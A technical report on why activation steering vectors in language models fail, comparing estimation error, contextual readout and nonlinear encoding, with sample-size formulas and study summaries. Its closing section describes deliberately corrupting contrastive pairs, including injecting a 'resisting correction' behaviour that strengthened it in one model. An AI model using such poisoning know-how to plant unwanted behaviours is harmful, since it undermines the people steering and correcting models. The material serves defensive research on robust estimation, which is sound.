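# Experiments that separate estimation error, contextual readout and nonlinearity as causes of steering failure

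## Steering vectors and three explanations of why they fail

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Llama-2-7b-Chat, the Meta model used in much of the work on this question, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. To steer the model, a researcher adds a fixed vector, called the *steering vector*, to the activation at a chosen layer, and the remaining layers process the altered activation. A good steering vector makes the model refuse more often, for example, or flatter its users less.

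Steering works well for some behaviours. For many others, the effect is weak, appears only on some prompts, or is the opposite of what was intended. There are three possible explanations. The researcher may have estimated the vector badly. The later layers may respond to the same vector differently depending on the rest of the prompt. Or there may be no single vector, because the model encodes the concept differently in different contexts. Better data would fix only the first problem, so it matters which one is causing the failure, but all three can produce the same average result.

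### Building a vector and measuring what it does

The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts from *contrastive pairs*, which are pairs of inputs meant to differ only in the target behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example from a dataset about preferring small immediate rewards. The prompt offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars after a week, as options A and B. The two inputs are identical except for the final letter, which selects the impatient answer in one and the patient answer in the other.

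Write xᵢ⁺ for the input of pair i that shows the behaviour, xᵢ⁻ for the input that does not, and h(x) for the activation at the chosen layer and token position. Each pair then has an activation difference,

dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻),

and the steering vector is the average of these differences over n pairs:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ.

The average of the differences equals the mean positive activation minus the mean negative one, hence the name *difference in means*. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour.

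To see whether this did anything, researchers mostly use questions with two possible answers. The model gives every candidate next token a score, its logit. The *logit difference* is

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻),

with y⁺ the answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ the opposite answer. *Steerability* is how much m rises per unit of α. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, who introduced the measure, ran each prompt at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5 and took the slope of the best-fitting straight line. Because those strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope reduces to

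s = Σₖ αₖ m(αₖ) / Σₖ αₖ²,

where the denominator equals 7. For a whole dataset, m(αₖ) is the mean over prompts; for a single prompt it is that prompt's own value.

An *anti-steerable example* is an input on which steering moves the logit difference the wrong way, meaning m(h + αv) − m(h) < 0 for a positive α. The share of such inputs in a dataset measures how reliable steering is, which the average effect may not show.

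The remaining quantity describes the pairs and involves no steering at all. *Directional agreement* is the mean cosine similarity between the single differences and their average:

(1/n) Σᵢ (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖).

It equals 1 when the differences for every pair point the same way and falls towards 0 as they scatter. Scatter also shortens v, because opposed differences cancel in the average. Braun found that a typical single difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. At α = 1, a behaviour with scattered pairs is therefore steered less strongly and in a less certain direction.

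### What failure looks like

Early demonstrations of steering reported averages, whereas Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of model-written questions about personality, opinions and attitudes to power. For each dataset, they built the vector from 40% of the examples, used 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and tested on the remaining half.

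The effect varied widely from input to input in every dataset, and for some inputs it was negative. Datasets with high median steerability usually had one broad cluster of values, while those with low median steerability often had two separate clusters, one of which was sometimes below zero. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. Part of the variation across inputs depended on which letter or word stood for the behaviour in the answer options, even though the researchers had balanced these, but in many datasets most of it remained unexplained. The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between their steerabilities, which a quirk of one model would not explain.

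Tan and colleagues guessed at why some behaviours could not be steered. Their datasets might have been too small or too poor, the model might not represent the behaviour linearly, or the label might cover several behaviours that the model represents separately. They left testing these ideas to later work.

A year later, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the pattern on 36 datasets of the same kind, again with Llama-2-7b-Chat. The paper also compared seven types of prompt for eliciting the behaviour in the pairs, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. All seven produced vectors with a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. About a third of all test inputs still moved the wrong way, from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. Braun's thesis,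 which covers the same experiments at greater length, reports that the logit difference on the six most steerable datasets rose by between 2.12 and 3.15 on average, depending on the prompt type. On the six least steerable, the average change was negative for some prompt types.

Vectors built for the same behaviour from the same questions, but with different prompt types, steered about equally well even though their pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86. It is therefore risky to infer from a vector's effects that it is the only direction for a behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with experiments on two models and five traits, in which many geometrically distinct vectors produced indistinguishable behaviour.

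### Three places for the fault to lie

A little calculus locates the possible faults. Treat m as a function of the activation h at the steered layer, and let g(h) be its gradient: the vector that records how fast m changes as each entry of h changes. For a small push,

m(h + αv) − m(h) ≈ α g(h) · v.

The gradient, called the *readout* below, summarises how the later layers respond to a small change at this layer. The effect of steering on a prompt is the strength times the dot product of the vector and the readout on that prompt.

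When α is large, the readout can change between h and h + αv, so the average gradient along that path has to replace g(h). *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) computes this average for refusal, using gradients at evenly spaced points between the unsteered and steered activations. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) instead uses second derivatives of the logits along the steering direction to bound how far steering can shift the output distribution.

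Let δ(x) be the activation change that turns the concept on in context x. With a perfectly clean contrastive pair, the activation difference would be δ(x). In the ideal case, δ and g are the same in every context and v points along δ, so steering shifts every prompt equally. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives this result for the log-odds of a concept. If the concept is linearly represented and the readout is aligned with it, steering adds a term that is proportional to the steering strength and does not depend on the prompt. Shifting two-thirds of prompts up and a third down is far from this ideal, and in each explanation a different symbol accounts for the gap.

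According to the *estimation error* explanation, steering fails because the computed vector v does not work, even though at least one constant vector would, and many may work equally well. Part of the error in v is sampling noise, which shrinks as the researcher adds pairs. The rest is bias, which does not shrink and can arise, for example, when the positive inputs share some irrelevant feature.

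In the *contextual readout* explanation, steering fails because of g. The concept lies along the same δ in every context and v matches it, but later layers respond to that direction strongly in one context, weakly in another, and with the opposite sign in a third.

In the *nonlinear encoding* explanation, steering fails because δ, the change that switches the concept on, varies systematically with the context or with how much of the concept is already present, so no constant vector can produce it everywhere.

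Papers use different names for these explanations. Braun's thesis borrows "estimation error" and "approximation error" from statistics. Approximation error there means that the transformation that would work is not a constant shift. This covers both nonlinear encoding and contextual readout, because a readout that flips between prompts also requires different shifts on different prompts. The thesis separately lists context-dependent geometry, badly chosen steering strengths, and shifts that move activations off-manifold, outside the region the model produces on ordinary inputs.

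*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) draws the distinction in yet another way. Billa applies the model's final output matrix directly to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and checks whether the right answer ranks first. He then repeats the test after a small trained nonlinear network has corrected the activations. On geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, such as naming the country that Paris is the capital of, the corrected activations gave the right answer every time and the uncorrected ones 28% of the time at best. Billa calls a concept with such a gap "nonlinearly encoded". But a constant δ could produce the same gap if it didn't align with the output matrix at that layer. He acknowledges that the logit lens tests alignment with one particular projection, not whether some other linear map would find the concept. In this report's terms,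 his result does not separate readout from encoding.

Some of this blurring is inherent in the subject. Suppose a concept has a constant direction at layer 10, and layer 15 reverses its sign whenever the prompt contains a negation. At layer 10, this is contextual readout. A researcher who records the pairs at layer 20 would find activation differences that point in opposite directions and call it nonlinear encoding. The definition of the concept also matters. If "concept on" means "whatever raises the logit difference", every flipped readout is a flipped δ by definition. The distinction between contextual readout and nonlinear encoding therefore holds only for a stated layer, and only if the concept is defined by the contrast between the inputs, independently of the output.

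### One average, three causes

A constructed example shows how much the average leaves out. Suppose activations have two entries, α = 1, and every steering vector is rescaled to length 1.

In the estimation error case, the readout is g = (1, 0) on every prompt and the concept is δ = (1, 0) in every context. But the pairs also differ in something irrelevant along the second axis. Each activation difference is (1, 1.33), which rescales to v = (0.6, 0.8). The effect is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = +0.6 on every prompt.

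With contextual readout, δ = (1, 0) everywhere, and the researcher's estimate v = (1, 0) is exact. The readout is (1, 0) on 80% of prompts, where the effect is +1, and (−1, 0) on the other 20%, where the effect is −1. The average effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6.

For nonlinear encoding, let the concept and the readout flip together on 20% of prompts, so that δ and g are both (1, 0) on most prompts and both (−1, 0) on the rest. Left to itself this model is entirely consistent, since switching the concept on raises m by 1 in every context. The trouble starts with averaging. The mean activation difference is (0.6, 0), which rescales to v = (1, 0). Steering with it gives +1 on 80% of prompts and −1 on 20%, and once more the average is +0.6. (Without the rescaling the average would be only +0.36.)

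| Cause | Steering vector | Effect on 80% of prompts | Effect on 20% of prompts | Average | Activation differences | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | (0.6, 0.8) | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | (1, 1.33) in every pair | 1 |
| Contextual readout | (1, 0) | +1 | −1 | +0.6 | (1, 0) in every pair | 1 |
| Nonlinear encoding | (1, 0) | +1 | −1 | +0.6 | (1, 0) in 80% of pairs, (−1, 0) in 20% | 0.6 |

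Single-prompt effects reveal the badly estimated vector, which steers too weakly on every prompt and reverses on none. Only the activation differences distinguish contextual readout from nonlinear encoding, because the two cases have the same effect on every prompt and the gradient g flips on the same 20% of prompts in both.

Real data are harder to interpret. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a stray component of v can lie along an axis where the readout changes sign from prompt to prompt. A badly estimated vector can then cause reversals too, so anti-steerable examples alone do not rule out estimation error. Real pairs are also noisy, so a directional agreement of 0.6 might mean that δ flips on a fifth of prompts, or that δ is constant and each pair contains a lot of irrelevant variation.

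Two studies interpret this ambiguity differently. Braun and colleagues found that low agreement goes with poor steering and concluded that such behaviours lack a coherent direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same association across six models and 38 datasets, but suggest that a true direction exists and that agreement tracks how well the average recovers it. The first explanation concerns δ and the second concerns v, and the correlation alone is consistent with both.

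### What each cause predicts

To tell the causes apart, a researcher can therefore add pairs, move to another context, raise the strength, or replace the constant vector with another intervention, and observe the effect. An *optimised constant vector* is a single steering vector trained directly on the desired output, without averaging activations. A *context-dependent intervention* adds different vectors on different prompts. If these vectors imitate the natural change δ(x), the intervention fixes the nonlinear case in the example but not contextual readout. If they are trained on the output, it fixes both, because it can learn to steer in the opposite direction wherever the readout flips, so its success doesn't show which of the two caused the failure.

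Varying the steering strength α is the weakest of these tests. In the example, raising α from 1 to 1.67 gives the badly estimated vector the full effect of +1, but also produces a push of 1.33 along the irrelevant axis. Measuring the effect in probabilities can also mislead. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that in a simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises with α, peaks and then falls, and that the location of the peak varies with context. The readout in that model is one fixed matrix, so the difference between any two logits is linear in α, with the same slope in every context. The probabilities rise and fall because they must sum to 1 across tokens. A curve in probabilities is therefore not evidence of contextual readout unless the logit difference also curves.

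The table gives the predictions for each cause acting alone, with pushes small enough for the local approximation to hold.

| Cause | More contrastive pairs | Another context | Greater strength | Another intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: sampling noise | v turns towards a vector that works; steerability rises, then levels off | Similar shortfall everywhere, unless a stray component of v meets a varying readout | Logit difference rises in a shallow straight line; extra strength makes up the shortfall but adds irrelevant movement | An optimised constant vector works on all prompts; a context-dependent one adds nothing |
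| Estimation error: bias | v settles on the wrong vector; steerability levels off too low | As for sampling noise; pairs built in another way give a different v | As for sampling noise | As for sampling noise |
| Contextual readout | No gain once v is stable | Activation differences keep their direction while the effect changes size or sign | Successes and reversals grow together | The best constant vector still fails on some prompts; adding δ(x) does not help; a context-dependent vector trained on the output does |
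| Nonlinear encoding | No gain once v is stable | Activation differences change direction; a vector estimated afresh in the new context works there | Successes and reversals grow together | The best constant vector still fails on some prompts; adding δ(x) helps, and so does a context-dependent vector trained on the output |

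## How the direction improves with more examples

Adding contrastive pairs is the simplest of these tests. It needs no new method, and sampling noise should shrink at a predictable rate. A stable vector needs more pairs when the activation differences vary more from pair to pair.

### How quickly the average settles

Let μ be the vector a researcher would get by averaging an unlimited number of pairs of the same kind. Each activation difference equals μ plus a deviation,

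dᵢ = μ + εᵢ.

The deviations average to zero, and σ² is their mean squared length. With n pairs, the steering vector is

vₙ = μ + (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ.

If the pairs are independent, their deviations partly cancel, and the noise left in the average has a mean squared length of σ²/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any given direction. So μ and the noise form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, with vₙ as the long side, and

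cos(vₙ, μ) ≈ ‖μ‖ / √(‖μ‖² + σ²/n).

For n = 1, this is the typical cosine similarity between a single difference and μ, which is the directional agreement c. Therefore σ²/‖μ‖² = 1/c² − 1, and substituting gives

cos(vₙ, μ) ≈ 1 / √(1 + (1/c² − 1)/n).

| Directional agreement c | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 100 pairs | 250 pairs | 500 pairs | Pairs needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 28 |
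| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 917 |

When c is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, so a sample large enough for one behaviour can be far too small for another. For example, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs for each vector. That gives a cosine of 0.91 with the limit if c = 0.3, but only 0.58 if c = 0.1.

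Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) provide independent support for the 1/n term in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They studied directions that separate examples of a concept from randomly chosen examples. They proved that, with the concept examples held fixed, the variance of the direction falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The result covers several ways of computing the direction, including difference in means, and their experiments on images, text and tabular data agreed with it.

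The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but in real datasets they often aren't. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built vectors for 50 behaviours. For each behaviour, they combined 20 questions with five prompts that elicit it and five that elicit its opposite or a neutral response. This produces 200 examples per behaviour but only five prompt wordings on each side. The effects of particular wordings are therefore averaged over five cases rather than 100, and adding more questions would not reduce them.

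High dimension matters because it keeps the noise perpendicular to μ. If the deviations lie mostly along a few axes, such as whether the behaviour's answer is A or B, the noise can by chance point partly along μ or against it, and individual samples then land further from the predicted cosine. Finally, the activation differences should have similar lengths, because longer ones affect the average more, while directional agreement counts every pair equally. Braun plotted these lengths for 36 datasets. Each distribution was roughly single-peaked and symmetric, and the distributions were about equally wide after the lengths were divided by their dataset's mean.

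If the positive and negative inputs come from unrelated questions, σ² is the sum of the two groups' variances. The ratio ‖μ‖²/σ² is then the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai found to correlate with steerability, and the cosine becomes 1/√(1 + 1/(n × ratio)). Using the same question in both inputs of a pair usually reduces σ², because whatever the question contributes to both activations cancels in the difference.

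Researchers who want to use the formula have to estimate c, and small samples overstate it. Each difference is part of the average it is compared with, so the measured agreement is about

√(c² + (1 − c²)/n).

Ten differences that point in random directions have an agreement of about 0.32 with their own average. With 250 differences, this baseline falls to 0.06, and a true c of 0.1 is measured as 0.12. A researcher can correct the measured value ĉ for this inflation with c² ≈ (nĉ² − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of differences.

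### Braun's convergence experiment

To find out how many pairs a stable vector needs, Braun recorded activations for 500 contrastive pairs from each of the 36 datasets at layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-Chat. The reference vector for each dataset was the average of its 500 activation differences. Braun then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15, with 25 draws at each size, and measured the cosine similarity between each subset's vector and the reference.

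The similarity generally rose with the number of pairs, though the rate varied quite a bit between datasets. Most datasets passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun therefore judged about 150 pairs sufficient for most datasets and used 250 in the other experiments.

These results are close to what the formula predicts. When all differences have the same length, directional agreement (c) equals the length of the steering vector divided by the length of a single difference. Based on the lengths Braun measured, c is about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. At c = 0.25, the formula gives 0.93 for 100 pairs and 0.95 for 150.

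Braun repeated the experiment with 10 to 100 pairs, in steps of 10, and coloured each curve by how steerable the dataset was. The less steerable datasets generally converged more slowly. Slow convergence is a direct consequence of low directional agreement, and the correlation between agreement and steerability has several possible explanations, so this result does not establish that noisy vectors cause poor steering. Whether they do depends on how much noise remains at the sample size used for steering.

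Braun's similarities are somewhat too high for answering that, because every subset comes out of the 500 pairs that make up the reference. The two vectors share part of their noise, which makes them look alike even where μ contributes nothing. With q = 1/c² − 1, n pairs in the subset and N in the reference, the expected similarity is

cos(vₙ, v_N) ≈ √((1 + q/N) / (1 + q/n)).

The similarity between the direction computed from n pairs and the direction computed from all N pairs exceeds the former's similarity to μ by a factor of √(1 + q/N). If the pairs have no common direction at all, the similarity between the two computed directions equals √(n/N), so a subset of 150 out of 500 pairs would still score 0.55.

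The correction is small for most of Braun's datasets. A score of 0.95 with 150 of 500 pairs implies that c is at least about 0.2. The cosine similarity between the 150-pair vector and its limit is then at least 0.93, and for the 250-pair vectors that Braun used for steering it is about 0.95 or more. If both vectors have the same length, and the remaining noise raises the logit difference as often as it lowers it, a cosine similarity of 0.95 reduces the average effect by about 5%. A reduction this small cannot explain why some behaviours hardly respond to steering, or why half the inputs in the worst dataset moved the wrong way. The argument does not cover the minority of datasets that scored below 0.95, which may include some of the least steerable ones.

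### Splitting the pairs in half

To avoid the shared noise, a researcher can divide the pairs at random into two halves, compute a steering vector from each half, and measure the cosine similarity r between the two. Since the halves have no pair in common, their noise is independent. Each half-sample vector has a similarity of about √r with μ, because r is the product of two equal cosines. Solving the sample-size formula for twice as many pairs gives the similarity of the full-sample vector:

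cos(vₙ, μ) ≈ √(2r / (1 + r)).

The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown correction. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) analyses the same estimator for correlations between averaged brain recordings. It averages the corrected value over many splits and sets negative averages to zero before taking the root. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) splits its human respondents 1,000 times and uses the square root to estimate how well a noise-free prediction could correlate with the survey results.

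Comparing two halves of the data has the largest advantage over comparing a subset with the full set when the pairs scatter most. Suppose a researcher has 500 pairs and c = 0.1. A vector from 250 of them has a similarity of 0.85 with the limit. Comparing it with the 500-pair vector gives 0.93, which is too high. Comparing the vectors from the two halves gives 0.72, and the square root of 0.72 is the correct 0.85. The corrected value for the vector from all 500 pairs is 0.91. If the pairs had no common direction, the comparison with the 500-pair vector would still give 0.71, while the similarity between the two halves would be about zero.

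Split-half values also help in comparing vectors built in different ways, because noise in either vector lowers the similarity between them. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context changes a model's answers, gives the standard correction for correlations, in which the observed value equals the true one times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For steering vectors, the observed similarity equals the similarity between the two limits (the vectors that unlimited data would give) times each vector's similarity to its own limit. Braun's vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 across prompt types. Even if each of those two vectors had a similarity of only 0.85 to its own limit, noise would account for a factor of 0.72, and the similarity between the limits would be just 0.10. The two prompt types would therefore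 still have almost perpendicular vectors with unlimited data.

### Steering effect against number of pairs

Whether behaviour improves along with the direction depends partly on how the researcher scales the vector. For a small push, the effect of the unscaled vector is

α g · vₙ = α g · μ + α g · (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ.

The term with μ is the same for every n, and the noise term averages to zero over repeated draws of the pairs. So at a fixed strength, using more pairs makes the effect more consistent from draw to draw but does not change its average. Average steerability rises with n only if every vector has the same length.

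Small samples produce longer vectors, and all of the extra length is noise. With c = 0.3, the noise is about as long as μ for ten pairs and about a third as long as μ for 100 pairs. Increasing the strength of a small-sample vector therefore adds much more irrelevant movement than a large-sample vector would for the same push along μ.

Results from Bas and Novak fit this account. They varied the number of examples and tried steering coefficients from 1 to 10 on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 grading the responses. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients. Vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose, and response quality collapsed only at higher coefficients. The raw activation differences also shrank as the sample grew, as expected if noise cancels. But this means the same coefficient changed the activations less when the vector came from more data, so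 shorter vectors may explain some of the tolerance for higher coefficients. Rescaling the vectors to the same length would separate this effect from any improvement in direction. The published curve shows only one of the 50 behaviours, a vegan persona.

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compares training set sizes more systematically, using the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. Hao and colleagues measured how often the steered model chose the answer matching the target behaviour, and averaged the results over personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as power-seeking. Vectors from 160 examples, 20% of the training set, did almost exactly as well as vectors from the full set. They then tried sizes from the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). They put the point of diminishing returns at around 80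 examples and saw the curves begin to converge beyond 100.

The plateau at 100 examples is about where a behaviour with c = 0.3 should level off, since going from 100 to 250 pairs improves its cosine by only 3%. With c = 0.1, the same increase improves the cosine by 19%. An average over behaviours can look flat while a few of those with low c are still improving, so a particular behaviour may need more than 100 examples.

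Side effects shrank much sooner. Hao and colleagues also tested the steered models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With a vector from a single example, the 8B model scored 31% below the unsteered model, and the 70B model scored 60% below. With five examples, the 8B model scored 3% above its baseline, and it stayed near that level with more. The 70B model scored 9% below its baseline with five examples and between 7% and 14% below with more. This remaining loss does not look like the result of sampling noise.

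A vector trained directly on the desired output still needs data. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trained vectors on 3 to 72 examples and found that scores, averaged over three random seeds, generally rose with the number of examples. The formula for averages does not apply to such vectors, but they too depend on which examples are sampled. An optimised constant vector that fails after training on a few examples may need more of them.

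*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of its full-data improvement each of 23 steering methods and baselines achieves with less data on two Gemma 2 models, and found sharp differences. Dividing by the full-data result makes the methods comparable, but full data here means 72 pairs per concept. According to the formula, a difference in means from 72 pairs has a cosine of 0.94 with its limit, the direction that unlimited pairs would give, when c = 0.3 and only 0.65 when c = 0.1. A method could therefore achieve all of its full-data improvement with fewer pairs and still be well short of its limit.

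Yang and colleagues also examine sampling noise more directly in this benchmark. They measure how much the improvement varies between training sets of equal size, since sampling noise would cause such variation. As a control, they shuffle the examples into two random groups before taking the difference in means. The resulting vector contains no systematic information about the concept, so any effect it has shows what noise alone can do.

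The method that needed the most pairs before its gains levelled off does not average the differences. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AUSteer, which uses contrastive pairs to select at most 100 individual activation entries and then scales them up or down. To choose them, it counts the pairs in which an entry is higher for the positive input than for the negative one. On Gemma 2 9B, accuracy improved with more pairs, but 300 to 500 pairs gave nearly the same accuracy as 1,000.

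Selection plausibly needs more data than averaging. If an entry is higher for the positive input in 80% of all pairs, a sample of 300 pairs estimates that share with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 reduces the error to 1.3. When about a hundred entries are chosen from thousands, errors of this size can change which ones are chosen. The AUSteer figures show how many pairs its selection needs to become good enough, but they provide little evidence about how many an ordinary steering vector needs.

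In all of these curves, the examples are treated as interchangeable. *Genesis Steering* (2026) ranked examples by how likely they were to have been in the model's training data, and built vectors from the 128 highest- or lowest-ranked examples on each side. For Tülu-3-8B, the vector drawn mostly from the model's own training data steered better than vectors from random subsets of the same size. Choosing examples this way changes the population they come from, and therefore μ, so a vector built from random examples can converge fully and still be worse than one built from well-chosen examples.

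### What a plateau shows

If two halves of the data give nearly the same vector, and that vector still fails, sampling noise is not the cause. This conclusion applies only to the behaviour, layer and method of building pairs that were tested, so researchers have to repeat the check when they change any of them. A plateau in the behaviour score alone is weaker evidence, because the score can level off while the vector is still noisy if the model already gives the desired answer to every question where steering can change its answer.

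The share of anti-steerable examples can also remain unstable after the vector has converged. Wenkmann and Garreau analyse a closely related quantity, the share of inputs on which a small push along the concept direction raises the score for a given class. They show that the variance of this share may not shrink to zero with more data if some inputs have no sensitivity to the direction. On those inputs, the sign of the effect depends on whatever noise remains, however small. Researchers should therefore check whether vectors from different halves of the data reverse the same inputs, and by how much. Large reversals on the same inputs suggest a systematic cause.

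Convergence also doesn't show that the concept has a single direction. In the constructed example of nonlinear encoding, adding more pairs only gives the majority direction again. A perfectly stable vector is also compatible with contextual readout.

A stable vector can still be the wrong one. If every pair contains the same irrelevant difference, that difference is part of μ, and averaging over more pairs will not remove it. Tan and colleagues suggested that concept directions may include spurious factors to different degrees in different models.

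## Errors in the direction that more data does not remove

As the number of pairs grows, the vector approaches a limit, μ. Whether μ can steer the model depends on how the researcher turns the pairs into a vector and on what else differs between the two sides of each pair. A researcher can detect an error from either source by training a constant vector directly on the model's output and checking whether it works where the vector averaged from the pairs fails.

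### Estimators that settle on another direction

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compare difference in means with several other ways to get a vector from contrastive pairs. They use an artificial dataset for which a perfect steering vector exists, because in every pair the positive activation equals the negative one plus the same vector v\*. Difference in means returns v\* exactly. Another method takes the first principal component of all the activations, the direction along which they vary most, which in this dataset is nearly orthogonal to v\*.

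Suppose v\* has length L, and differences between questions spread the activations along a perpendicular axis with variance τ². Along v\*, half of the activations are at 0 and half are at L, so their variance is L²/4. If τ is greater than L/2, the first principal component is the question axis instead of v\*, and more data only makes the estimate of that axis more precise.

Taking the principal component of the activation differences avoids this problem, because the question's contribution cancels within each pair. But standard PCA first subtracts the mean difference μ, so the component describes only how the pairs deviate from μ. In the artificial dataset, all the differences are identical, so nothing remains after the subtraction and the component is undefined. With real pairs, skipping the subtraction keeps the component close to the direction of μ, as long as ‖μ‖² is well above the variance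 of the deviations along any single axis.

Im and Li also train a classifier to separate positive from negative activations and use its weights as the vector. In the artificial example, this vector points in about the right direction but is much too short, which a larger steering strength would fix.

They then ran all four methods on seven behaviours in Llama-2-7b-Chat, at the same layer, and chose the best strength for each method using separate validation questions. Difference in means did best on every behaviour. On refusal, the answer showing the behaviour had an average probability of 88% with difference in means, 79% with the classifier and 64% with the principal component of the differences. On self-awareness, the figures were 65%, 40% and 36%.

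Im and Li explain this with a theorem: the mean difference minimises the average squared distance between a steered negative activation and its positive partner. The proof takes one line, since

E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − μ‖² + ‖μ − v‖²,

and only the last term depends on v. The readout g does not appear in it. Two errors of equal length count the same in this distance, even if the later layers ignore one and respond strongly to the other. The theorem therefore makes μ the best constant vector for imitating positive activations, which need not be the best one for changing the output.

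### What else the pairs contain

In a multiple-choice pair, the two inputs differ in the behaviour and also in the final letter. Let b be the part of the activation difference that belongs to the behaviour, and ℓ the change from writing B to writing A. If option A shows the behaviour in a share p of the pairs, the average difference is

μ = b + (2p − 1)ℓ.

A 55 to 45 split between the answer letters leaves a tenth of the letter component ℓ in the vector. If ℓ is ten times as long as the behaviour component b, the two then contribute equal length. The vector pushes the model towards A on every prompt, which raises the steering effect when A is the target answer and lowers it when B is. The prompts then appear to form two clusters, one possibly with a negative effect, even though nothing is wrong with how the model encodes the behaviour.

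Tan and colleagues balanced the letters and still found such clusters. The letter that was easier to steer towards varied by dataset, with B easier for accepting changes to one's goals and A easier for self-awareness. When the options were Yes and No, steering towards Yes was usually easier. Balancing removes only the part of the letter's contribution that exactly reverses when the options swap. Any other part stays in μ, and the later layers may also respond differently to the same vector depending on which letter is the target. The 2024 results do not separate these two possibilities. Plotting the prompts by target letter takes little effort, and researchers should do it before attributing reversals to the encoding.

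Some pairs may be wrong. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged up to 40% of the pairs for six behaviours that can be steered well with clean data. They computed each vector from 800 pairs, using Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Steering generally still worked with 10–20% of the pairs damaged, but could deteriorate sharply beyond that.

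The damage from corrupted pairs depends on the type of corruption. Replacing a share p of the pairs with random strings of characters leaves about (1 − p)μ, because random text adds no consistent difference. Swapping the labels in a share p leaves (1 − 2p)μ. Both shorten the vector without changing its direction. Anderson and colleagues found this pattern in their measurements, where the vector's cosine similarity with the clean vector barely changed while its projection onto the clean vector shrank. Random text had little effect on steering, but swapped labels degraded it noticeably above 20%, where the formula gives less than 60% of the original length. Much of this loss comes from the shorter vector, because the experiments kept the steering strength that suited the clean vector, and retuning the strength would recover most of it. Swapped labels also increase sampling noise relative to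 μ. For pairs that already scatter widely, a vector needs about 2.8 times as many pairs to reach the same cosine similarity when 20% of the labels are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

Pairs from a different behaviour do change the vector's direction. If a fraction p of the pairs come from a behaviour with vector μ′, the mixture is (1 − p)μ + pμ′, where μ is the clean vector. In one experiment, the clean behaviour was coordinating with other AIs, the injected behaviour was resisting correction, and their vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.67. If the two vectors are equally long, the mixture has a cosine of 0.98 with the clean vector at 20% contamination, 0.91 at 30% and 0.75 at 40%, while its length along the clean vector falls to 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33 of the original. This is consistent with the observed tolerance up to 20%. The clean vector points partly against μ′, but at 40%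 the mixture is perpendicular to μ′, so steering no longer suppresses the injected behaviour. Anderson and colleagues found that the injected behaviour grew stronger in Llama, but not in some of the same tests on Mistral and OLMo.

To repair the damage, they replaced each of the two means with a robust estimate by Lee and Valiant, which gives less weight to activations far from the centre of the data. With up to 30% random text, the resulting vector steered as well as one from clean pairs. With swapped labels, it nearly matched the clean vector except at 40%, mainly because the robust estimate restored the vector's length. The estimate also removed most of the effect of injected behaviours that oppose the intended one. It was less reliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one, and in one case it discarded the genuine examples and moved the vector closer to the injected behaviour.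 Most of the other robust estimators they tried did no better than the ordinary mean.

Anderson and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 8,068 training examples. The results varied less from run to run, but contamination did about as much harm as before, as we would expect from a bias.

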